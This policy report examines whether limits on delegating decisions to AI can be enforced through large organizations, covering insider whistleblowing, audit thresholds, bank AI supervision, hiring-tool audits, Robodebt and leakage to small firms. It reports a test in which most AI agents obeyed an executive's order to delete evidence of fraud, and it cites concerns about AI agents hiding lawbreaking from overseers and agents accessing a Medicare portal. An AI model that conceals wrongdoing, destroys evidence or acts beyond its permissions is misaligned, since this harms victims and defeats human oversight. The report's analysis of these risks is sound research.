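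The census evidence suggests that few firms have so far automated more than a handful of tasks, so most large organizations probably still have employees who can tell an auditor what happened.

### Similar arguments about governments

Several authors have made a related argument about AI and the loss of human cooperation, mostly in states. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) observe that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. They call this "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny and expect obedient AI agents, which they name AI henchmen, to weaken it. Governments' dependence on soldiers, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, is a similar check because security forces can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do.

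*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems, is closer to the tax model because it covers records as well as people. A traditional coup requires many conspirators, and human intermediaries leave paper trails, whereas a small group with very advanced AI might need few people and leave less of a trail.

These arguments are mainly about people who refuse to take part, whereas the employees in Kleven and colleagues' model check the firm by revealing what it does. Automation could remove both checks. A clerk who won't backdate an approval stops that fraud even if she never tells anyone, and the firm loses that check when software replaces her.

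O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI henchman might conceal its lawbreaking from its own boss, so that the boss can plausibly deny knowing about it. Then *n* is zero, and no human can reveal anything. They also note that an AI agent has no personal fear of punishment. A human official who breaks the law may go to prison or be sued, but an agent without legal duties has reason to obey the law only insofar as it wants to keep its boss out of trouble.

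The people who remain may also find it harder to act. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes a concern in earlier work that digital environments could take away people's ability to disobey. For example, a lending system that blocks downloads and records every file an employee opens might make the 20 remaining bankers less likely to hand anything over. Automation would then lower *e* as well as *n* in the formula.

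### What could take the witnesses' place

An AI system can record and timestamp every application it receives and every decision it makes, which is more than most loan officers write down. Firms also have their own reason to keep such logs, because they need them to find faults. These logs could therefore supply the records that Kleven and colleagues' mechanism requires.

But the mechanism also requires someone to bring the records to the government's attention. Without a tip, logs are useful only if they are complete, the firm can't alter them, and an outsider has the right and the skill to read them. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can switch logging off or keep a second, sanitized log for inspectors. If a provider hosts the model, the provider may have a copy that the firm doesn't control, though a request log won't necessarily show whether a person approved the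 result afterwards.

A firm's customers, suppliers, lenders and shareholders also keep records. Value-added tax uses the buyer's records to check the seller's, since sellers want to report low sales and buyers want to report high purchases. In an experiment in Chile that Kleven and colleagues cite, random audit threats had much less effect on transactions that both buyer and seller reported, which suggests that double reporting had already deterred cheating on those transactions.

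This reply works only if some of the counterparties are large firms with reliable books, and if the counterparty knows the relevant fact. Kleven and colleagues argue that if every business were small and informal, value-added tax would break down from the bottom of the supply chain upwards. Even a supplier with reliable books may not know how its customer makes decisions. A timber supplier knows what a builder ordered and paid, but not whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. Counterparties' records are therefore useful for checking how much a firm trades, but not for checking how it decides. A limit on unsupervised AI spending would be easier to police with these records than a rule about human approval.

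**AI systems that report.** An AI agent sees the same files as the clerk it replaced, so it might refuse illegal orders or alert someone. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested this with a scenario in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. The researchers ran the scenario ten times for each model, and the agent complied in most runs. GLM 4.7 always obeyed, and DeepSeek v3.2 refused only once. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, and either told the executive that the orders were illegal or tried to warn employees or the authorities. GPT-5.2 always tried to warn other people in the building.

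Developers have released newer models since, and a staged scenario may not predict conduct in a real company. But the differences between models suggest a more lasting problem, which is that copies of the same model tend to behave alike. Having many employees is a good safeguard because each may act differently. In contrast, 480 copies of a model that always obeys add no chance of disclosure, while a single copy of one that always reports would be enough. The firm chooses which model to use, and it will choose an obedient one if it has something to hide.

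Developers' policies may also favour refusal over reporting. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave gives them only a weak duty to volunteer information to users, and the deploying company's business reasons can outweigh that duty. When Claude declines a task, Anthropic wants it to say so openly, as a conscientious objector "within the conversation", which informs only the person who gave the order.

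O'Keefe and colleagues also prefer refusal. They propose that the law require AI agents in high-stakes settings to obey core legal duties even when their principals order otherwise, and that governments bar agents from certain roles unless their developers can demonstrate that the agents will obey. If this worked, many offences would never happen and there would be less to report. It would help enforce a limit on delegation only if that limit were among the laws the agents had to follow, and if someone could verify that a firm used such agents. Verifying this would require another audit, which may again depend on insiders.

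A government could also use rewards to make each remaining person more likely to talk. If each employee has a 1% chance of talking (*e* = 1%), a secret shared by 500 employees will almost certainly get out. For a secret shared by 20 to be as likely to get out, each would have to be about 22 times as likely to talk. In Kleven and colleagues' version with rewards, any reward above 5% of the recovered sum makes evasion unsustainable among 20 people, because a large payment can change what everyone does, whereas the 1% represents accidents and quarrels.

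An insider who reports a violation can be rewarded with a share of what the violator owes. A tax evader owes the unpaid tax, but a bank that skips human approval may owe nobody anything, so the law would have to impose a large fine for the breach. The reward must also exceed what the insider gives up by reporting, which could be a great deal if 20 people share the profits of a business that once employed 500. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests paying only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation, since rewards may tempt people to invent one. It also lists who would know about undeclared use of a large computing cluster: the researchers and engineers involved, the officials who ordered it and the staff who manage the cluster. AI could eventually do several of those jobs, which would leave fewer people able to report a violation.

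Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation also matters. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for this protection by analogy with environmental law, where many offences are hard to detect without knowledgeable insiders. It argues that the need is even greater for AI, because its workings are internal to the organization that uses it.

### Who must have an audit

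Witnesses and records are of limited use if outsiders have no legal right of access to them. The most general legal check on a company is the statutory audit, in which an independent auditor examines its annual accounts. This audit does not necessarily cover AI decisions. The rules on which companies need one differ considerably between the United States and Europe.

In the United States, whether a company must be audited depends mainly on whether it is public or private. The Securities Exchange Act requires companies listed on a stock exchange to file audited accounts every year, whatever their size. An unlisted company generally must do the same if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who aren't accredited (wealthy or professional) investors. Other private companies have no general federal duty to get an audit, however large they are. One example is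 Cargill, a family-controlled grain trader with annual revenue of more than $100 billion. Banks have their own audit rules, and loan contracts often require borrowers to get an audit.

Britain and the European Union also require audits of private companies above a certain size. Under the UK Companies Act, for financial years that began on or after 6 April 2025, a private company generally needs an audit if it exceeds two of three limits: £15 million in turnover, £7.5 million in total assets and 50 employees. Banks and insurers need one regardless of size, and a company in a group must count the whole group's figures. The EU's Accounting Directive uses the same kind of test, with limits of €10 million, €5 million and 50 employees. Member states may raise the two financial limits to €15 million and €7.5 million and may also require audits of smaller companies.

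*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring staff and lets them act without human oversight. Suppose such a company grows to ten employees, with yearly revenue of 200 million and assets of 6 million in local currency.

| Company | Test for a general audit duty | Does the ten-person firm need an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| US, listed | Stock exchange listing | Yes |
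| US, private with few shareholders | None | No |
| UK, private | Two of: £15m turnover, £7.5m assets, 50 employees | No |
| EU, standard limits | Two of: €10m turnover, €5m assets, 50 employees | Yes |
| EU, highest permitted limits | Two of: €15m turnover, €7.5m assets, 50 employees | No, unless national law goes further |

With 60 employees and the same accounts, the British company would need an audit. It could end that requirement by replacing 50 employees with AI and staying under the limits for two consecutive years. A company with few staff needs an audit only if it exceeds both financial limits, and one that rents its computing power and pays out its profits may have few assets.

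This loophole is narrower than the example suggests. If customers of a firm with £200 million in revenue took two weeks to pay, their unpaid bills alone would push its assets above £7.5 million. A ten-person firm with £30 million in revenue could use the loophole much more easily, since its assets could equal three months' revenue before they reached that limit.

Other laws generally apply only to companies above a certain headcount. The EU's Whistleblower Protection Directive requires private companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels, with exceptions for sectors such as finance. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A ten-person company outside those excepted sectors would be exempt from both requirements even if it had a turnover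 of €10 billion. The Texas bill's exemption for small businesses would have worked differently across industries, because the Small Business Administration's size standards count employees in some industries and receipts in others.

Legislators can avoid the problem by basing thresholds on something that automation doesn't reduce. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models, reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a developer above that line can't escape them by cutting staff.

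## Whether auditors and regulators examine AI delegation in large organizations

The audits described above mostly concern a company's accounts. An auditor can approve those accounts without asking whether a person or an AI system made the decisions behind them, so the right to inspect an organization doesn't guarantee that anyone checks what it delegates to AI. An organization is *auditable* if an outsider has the right and the means to see how it makes decisions. It is *audited for AI use* only if someone examines what its AI decides, and it is *corrected* only if a bad finding makes it change.

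The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose large firms do two thirds of all AI delegation, authorities examine half of that, and they correct half of the breaches they examine. Authorities then effectively control about 17% of delegation, even though every large firm is auditable. The two halves are invented, but evidence from banks, employers, utilities, AI developers and governments gives some idea of how large the losses are.

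### American banks

Banks should be the best case for the concentration claim, because examiners inspect them regularly and they used statistical models to score borrowers long before chatbots existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or misreports its finances by relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes the result as a system of named accountability, in which each model had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring obligations. An auditor of AI delegation would ask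 for much the same things.

The three agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also supersedes a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws a handbook booklet on model risk and 1997 guidance on credit scoring, both of which examiners had used.

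The agencies have kept much of the old approach. They still describe it as good practice to test a model before its first use, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep an inventory of models. They also retain "effective challenge", which is criticism of a model throughout its life by experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. How much of this a bank should do depends on the model's complexity, how much business relies on it, and what the bank uses it for. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than list it and monitor its performance.

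But the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies say both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also exclude software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default. A bank could therefore pass a thoroughly validated credit score to an agent that decides on the loan, and the guidance would apply only to the score.

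The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, but another firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, points out that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had not themselves adopted an asset threshold. Either way, the agencies now concentrate on the largest banks, as supporters of the concentration claim would recommend.

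The agencies have also made the guidance voluntary. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not receive supervisory criticism for ignoring it. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to "unsafe or unsound" practices, but that is harder to show than a skipped validation. Orrick also notes that the agencies now put less weight on the independence of validators. The old guidance discussed separate reporting lines, pay practices and explicit authority to challenge developers. Under the new guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organization.

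Banks' AI agents are still subject to some supervision. Sullivan & Cromwell stress that banks' general risk management and governance expectations still apply to the excluded tools. The opinion piece in American Banker accepts that the 2011 framework fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents.

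CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, from June 2026, cited unnamed sources who said that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their AI use in areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about human oversight and "kill switches", and one source said that AI came up in every bank examination. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), three banking agencies were asking whether banks could track and audit their AI agents' decisions, whether people remained involved in key decisions, and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system.

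These questions bear directly on delegation, but both reports rest on anonymous accounts of private conversations. The June sources said that supervisors were gathering information rather than restricting particular uses, so banks had to answer questions about their delegation but apparently did not have to reduce it.

### The promised request and the November framework

In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks for comments and creates no duties. In a speech on 1 May (Federal Reserve, 2026), a Federal Reserve vice chair was still asking which parts of model risk management should apply to AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued the joint request by November. The FDIC published its own request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination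 program as AI threats grow*, but it concerned examinations of banks' information technology. In it, the FDIC mentioned agentic AI among the emerging technologies and asked how examiners could tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

The OCC went further on its own, issuing a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the title comes from an executive order and that the OCC applies the term to the technologies it used to call AI. The framework is the first that a federal bank regulator has released specifically for supervising AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

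The framework comes close to describing an audit of delegation. It suggests that a bank write down, in testable terms, what each system may do alone and what needs a person's approval, and keep an inventory that links every use to an owner, a provider and a set of permissions. Examiners may treat an agent's action outside its approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

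The OCC also distinguishes approval of each action from active monitoring of a system that acts independently, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that, under the framework, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt the system's actions, and that merely clicking a button to approve them will not necessarily count as oversight.

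Controls are supposed to grow with the potential consequences of failure, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day describes four illustrative risk tiers. The lowest is for systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and the most critical is for systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances.

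The table compares the two documents for a national bank with more than $30 billion in assets.

| System used in lending | April guidance | November framework |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model that scores applicants | Included | Less relevant |
| Agent that follows fixed rules and can move money | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it | Included, possibly as high risk |
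| Agent built on a language model | Excluded | Main subject |

The framework therefore fills much of the gap that the agencies left in April, but adds no obligations. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework contains no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown describes its language as largely permissive, with many things that a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework gives examiners a better list of questions, but their power to act on the answers still comes from older law.

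It also covers only the banks that the OCC supervises, which are national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026, their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers, which state examiners may use. The 79% is a share of the number of banks, many of them small, so it is a poor measure of how much lending or AI delegation state-supervised banks do.

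Examiners must also find AI that a bank may not know it has. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, a state examiner could ask for a bank's software inventory and records of recent platform changes even if the bank claims to use no AI. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or employees may be using unapproved tools, which surveys suggest is common in firms generally. The April guidance acknowledges that suppliers may withhold a model's code, data or methods. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports a proposal to replace the agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers with a less prescriptive version. Non-compliance with the new version would not by itself trigger supervisory action either.

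Correction is the weakest stage for American banks. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to abandon recent policies that, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, "raise the bar" for issuing and escalating criticism of banks. She was concerned that examiners could not keep up with risks from AI. Regulators could reply that they want to save criticism for serious financial dangers, and that examiners had applied earlier guidance too rigidly. Saving criticism for such dangers may be a sensible way to supervise banks, but it makes examiners less useful for enforcing a limit on delegation, because a bank can delegate a great deal without endangering its finances.

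This suggests that bank examiners look for something other than what such a limit would require. Mayer Brown infers that the OCC is concerned with harm to customers, counterparties, markets, critical operations and the bank itself. Suppose an agent makes all of a bank's small loans, treats customers fairly and loses less money than people did. It could pass every test in the framework, and Kulveit and colleagues would still count its decisions as a loss of human influence. The inventories and action records would help an authority measure that loss, but someone would first have to ask examiners to do so.

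### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have roughly measured how much autonomy UK financial firms give their AI. Their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published in November 2024, found that 75% of responding firms already used AI. Of the reported uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

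That 2% is the closest figure to delegation as defined here, though it is probably too low. Many of the other automated uses were semi-autonomous, and these also involved delegation because the system made a range of decisions itself and referred critical or ambiguous ones to people. The survey also counted each use equally, so a program that settles a million claims counted the same as one that sorts a department's post. It also predates most of the agents that examiners asked about in 2026.

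The regulators relied on firms' survey answers, but only 34% of firms claimed to completely understand the AI they used. Another 46% said they understood it partially, often because the model came from a supplier. A survey like this shows that a regulator can get large firms to describe their delegation, but checking whether the descriptions are accurate would take an inspection.

### Employers in New York City

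New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require the auditor to find out whether recruiters ever overrule the tool, so even perfect compliance would reveal little about how much employers delegate.

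Compliance seems to have been far from perfect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. The city's rules also apply only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules conclusions reached in another way. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and then it doesn't have to publish a report. Wright and colleagues call the outcome "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. A general limit on delegation would have the same problem if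 organizations could judge for themselves whether a person had really made the decision.

The city could ask companies about their use of these tools, but it seldom used this power well. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city department and published the results in December 2025. Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and the department had received only two about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff failed to direct three quarters of them to the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

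The gap between one and 17 is the most useful number here because both reviews covered the same companies, which were equally auditable each time. The difference came from how thoroughly the reviewers looked. The auditors did not establish that all 17 potential violations were actual ones. The small number of complaints is less informative about how employers behaved, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone that the employer should have published an audit of it.

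### Utilities

Electricity networks have stricter rules about who is in charge. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's reliability standard PER-003 requires the organizations that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time control desks with certified human operators. Regulators can impose large fines for violations, and auditors check the main grid operators about every three years.

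This is one of the few existing rules that would directly prevent an organization from removing the staff from a control room and leaving the work to AI. But it only governs who staffs the room, so an operator who accepts every AI recommendation complies as fully as one who works out each switching decision. To learn how much the operator decides, an auditor would need to check how often the actions taken departed from the system's recommendations.

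The European Union's AI Act regulates the software itself, and classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. Such systems must keep logs automatically, and people must be able to oversee them effectively and stop them. But for this category the developer assesses its own compliance, and no independent body approves the system before sale. Utilities are also easier to audit than their AI for now, because the EU has deferred the duties for this group of high-risk systems to December 2027.

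### AI developers

Information can reach a government slowly even from the companies that build advanced AI, which might seem the easiest to supervise because they are few and control the machines their agents run on. On 18 June 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI accessed a portal of Medicare, a public health insurance programme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

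The government therefore learned of the access 84 days after it happened. The company took between six and eleven weeks to discover it, then up to six more to inform the government. One incident can't establish a typical delay, and the company did report the access, which an anonymous individual might never have done. But an authority that depends on a developer's reports can't learn of a problem until the developer notices it. A shorter legal deadline for reporting would reduce only the time between the developer's discovery and its report.

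Outside audits might shorten the first part if auditors test how well a developer monitors its own agents. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of the developers of the most advanced models.

### Robodebt and the power to halt a central system

Government departments are among the most closely examined organizations, with oversight from public auditors, ombudsmen, courts and parliamentary committees. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an automated system can continue despite that scrutiny. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, but it delegated the kind of judgement this report considers, because officials stopped checking whether people had actually been overpaid benefits before the government demanded repayment.

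Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had declared while on benefits. If someone was unemployed for the first half of a year and earned A$26,000 in the second half, averaging gave A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, which made it look as though the person had hidden earnings while unemployed. Staff had previously asked employers for pay records to resolve such mismatches. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

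The scheme began in 2015 and ran for more than four years. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Robodebt was auditable, and outside bodies did audit it. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge the ruling, but nobody corrected the system for more than two and a half years afterward. Few people knew about the ruling because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in January 2017 and published a report in April, which recommended clearer letters and fairer procedures but left the question of legality unresolved. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt found that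 government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of averaging as early as 2014.

Individual lawsuits stopped the government from raising debts based on averaged income alone. The government cancelled one claimant's debt before a court could rule on the method. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. Shortly before the concession, the department told its staff to stop using the method.

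This ending supports the concentration claim better than the preceding four years do. Once the government accepted that the method was unlawful, a single instruction could halt it everywhere. The department also had records of whom it had pursued and how much each person had paid, so it could identify whom it owed refunds. If thousands of separate lenders or landlords had each used their own faulty calculation, an authority would have had to find each one, persuade or compel it to change, and hope that it had kept records.

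Central control also let one faulty rule reach hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands of independent users would probably make different mistakes, and some would make none. Large systems are easier to correct, but how much this helps depends on how quickly someone discovers the fault and is willing to act on it. Each month that Robodebt continued created more debts that later had to be undone.

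Halting a system also does more harm when other people rely on it. Australia could stop Robodebt easily because nobody needed the demands for repayment. A bank that has dismissed most of its loan officers would have to stop much of its lending if it switched off its lending agent, and a grid operator could tolerate even less interruption. The fallback procedures in the OCC's framework therefore matter as much as its kill switches. A regulator can order such a bank to stop using its agent, but the bank can continue lending only if it has kept enough people who know how to assess a loan.

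## Whether limits on large organizations push delegation to small ones

If a limit on delegation makes a bank keep paying its loan officers, a rival exempt from the limit can charge less and win some of the bank's customers. Part of the bank's lending then moves to a firm that delegates freely and may never be inspected. The leakage rate is the share of activity lost by restricted organizations that moves to unrestricted ones. If it is near zero, limits on large organizations may be enough, as the concentration claim supposes. If it is near 100%, the limits mostly change who delegates.

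### Large firms and a fringe of small ones

Economists have a standard model for a market in which a few large firms set the price and a fringe of small competitors accepts it. At any price, the large firms sell whatever customers want and the fringe doesn't supply:

Large firms' demand = market demand − fringe supply

A price rise costs the large firms sales in two ways, because customers buy less in total and the fringe produces more. The size of each loss depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1%. Let *d* be the elasticity of market demand (ignoring its minus sign), *g* the elasticity of fringe supply and *f* the fringe's share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by *d*% of the market and the fringe adds *f* × *g*%. The large firms lose the sum of the two, and they have only 1 − *f* of the market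 to lose it from, so the elasticity of demand for their output is:

(*d* + *f* × *g*) / (1 − *f*)

The fringe picks up only the second part of that loss:

Leakage rate = (*f* × *g*) / (*d* + *f* × *g*)

Suppose customers buy 100 units, 90 from large firms and 10 from a fringe of small firms. A limit on delegation raises the large firms' costs, and prices rise by 10%. If the elasticity of market demand is 1, customers now buy 90 units. If the fringe's supply elasticity is 5, its output grows by half, from 10 to 15 units, which leaves 75 for the large firms. The large firms lose 15 units and the fringe gains 5, so leakage is 33%.

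| Fringe supply elasticity | Fringe output | Large firms' output | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 0% |
| 1 | 11 | 79 | 9% |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 33% |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 67% |

Many markets have a fringe larger than 10%. American firms with fewer than 500 employees take in 35% of private-sector receipts, and with a fringe that size, an elasticity of 5 is enough for leakage of 64%.

These rates are for output, and the rates for delegation can differ. Suppose that before the limit both groups delegated half of their work, 45 units in the large firms and five in the fringe. The large firms then obey and delegate nothing. Even if the fringe grows to 30 units and delegates all of it, total delegation falls from 50 units to 30. So a limit can reduce total delegation substantially despite heavy leakage, although all the remaining delegation is in firms the limit doesn't reach.

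### Whether AI makes small firms' supply elastic

A small firm that wants to double its output usually has to find, hire and train people, which takes time and pushes up wages. AI labour removes much of that difficulty because firms can copy it cheaply.

A common textbook model of production gives some idea of how much this matters. A firm's supply elasticity in this model is *v* / (1 − *v*), where *v* is the share of revenue it spends on inputs it can expand without paying more per unit. A small freight broker that spends 20% of its revenue on software and office costs, which it can expand easily, and 60% on staff, which it can't, would have a supply elasticity of 0.25. If AI does the staff's work for the same money, *v* rises to 80% and the elasticity to 4, which would raise leakage in the 100-unit market from 2% to 29%.

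But the broker would need *v* to be about 95% to reach an elasticity of 20. The inputs it can't quickly buy more of, such as its standing with hauliers, its licence and its owner's attention, would together have to account for under 5% of revenue. As AI makes ordinary work cheaper, how fast a small firm can grow is likely to depend more on these inputs.

Small organizations face considerable barriers in the industries that supporters of the concentration claim have in mind. An electricity supplier can't copy a power station. A lender needs money to lend, and The MortgagePoint's *GAO Examines Rise and Risks of Nonbank Lending* (2026) points out that American mortgage companies without deposits depend on short-term credit lines, which may become unavailable in a downturn. An insurer needs a licence and reserves, and people hesitate to buy a pension from a company they have never heard of. Bookkeeping,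 translation and customer support require much less equipment, capital, regulatory approval and reputation.

AI might also weaken the barriers. A household's shopping agent could compare 300 insurers as easily as three and would not stay with the current one out of habit. But it would still need to judge which insurers will pay a claim, and it might well rely on size or a regulator's approval. An elasticity of 20 seems believable for services that a firm can deliver entirely by software, but much too high for banking or utilities.

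### Leakage from banks

Economists have measured leakage in lending, where regulators often tighten the rules for one kind of lender and leave another alone. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied Britain from 1998 to 2007. The British regulator set each bank its own minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, from 8% to 23%. British branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules, which typically required 8%.

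When stricter requirements reduced the regulated banks' lending growth by 1%, the foreign branches increased theirs by about 3%. The average branch lent only a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, but there were 173 branches and 104 regulated banks. Allowing for these differences in size and number, Aiyar and colleagues calculate that the branches replaced 32.9% of the lost lending. They regard this as a lower bound because borrowers could also turn to lenders abroad or to the capital markets.

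The result nearly equals the 33% in the example by coincidence. The branches also belonged to established banks with money and a reputation, which a start-up would lack.

South Korea may have had much more leakage. *Capital Regulation and Shadow Finance* (Lee, Lee and Paluszynski, 2023) found that the introduction of the Basel III international capital rules coincided with a 25% fall in credit from regulated banks and a rise "of similar magnitude" in credit from other lenders. If the two changes were about equal in money, nearly all of the lost lending moved to other lenders.

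The American mortgage market is the closest example of a limit that covers familiar, well-supervised institutions but misses newer ones. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and so escape much of banking regulation, nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) asked how much of this growth came from regulation and how much from better technology.

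They used the fact that the regulatory burden increased more for some banks than for others. Capital requirements rose, new rules penalized banks that held many rights to service mortgages, lawsuits followed the financial crisis, and some lenders got a stricter supervisor when their old one closed. Banks pulled back from lending more where they faced more of these pressures, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. A nationwide improvement in online lending could not easily explain that pattern, because it would have reached all these places at once.

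In an earlier version of the work, covering 3,117 counties, Buchak and colleagues estimated that shadow banks' share grew by 6.5 percentage points more in a county with average exposure to the lawsuits than in one with none. That estimate dropped to about 2.3 points when they controlled for big banks' share of each county's market. The control may account for big banks retreating for other reasons, but because big banks were also the main targets of the lawsuits, it could remove some of the real effect too. Using their full model of the market, they attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology.

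Even nonbinding guidance can cause leakage. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019), a lecture paper, describes guidance that American agencies issued in 2013 on loans to heavily indebted companies. The guidance kept banks such as JPMorgan out of the riskiest deals, and other lenders took them.

The shift in mortgages has continued. Mortgage companies made 64.2% of American home purchase loans in 2025, up from 44.6% in 2018, while banks' share fell from 42.5% to 30.1% (Richardson 2026, *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*). The shift may not last, since major banks' mortgage volume rose 20.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Nunes 2026, *Q2 data points to banks gaining mortgage share*).

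### French firms with 49 employees

Activity can also escape a limit without customers changing supplier, if firms stay below the size at which the limit starts. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined all French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found an unusually high number just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at the threshold.

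They compared this with a model in which better managers run larger firms. Without the laws, the number of firms should decline smoothly with size, so the bulge indicates how much growth owners give up to avoid the extra duties. They inferred from the bulge that the laws cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the national loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages are slow to fall, as they are in France, and 0.7% if wages adjust freely. Workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained, as expected from the fringe model.

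A modest cost was therefore enough to keep some firms small. But the firms in the bulge would otherwise have been only a little over the threshold, and a company with 5,000 employees won't shrink to 49 to avoid a 2.3% tax. This kind of avoidance would hardly weaken a limit aimed at big banks and utilities.

AI could make thresholds based on employee count more of a problem, because a firm that automates can stay at 49 employees and still expand its output. A threshold based on revenue would avoid this, though owners could still split a business into several companies unless the law counted them as one.

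### Outsourcing

A restricted firm can also keep its customers and contract out the decisions. Suppose the law requires a person to approve every large insurance claim at companies with more than 250 employees. An insurer could pay a contractor with 12 employees to assess its claims, and the contractor could leave them all to AI. The leakage rate, measured by output, would be zero because the insurer's sales don't change, even though all of those decisions would now be outside the limit.

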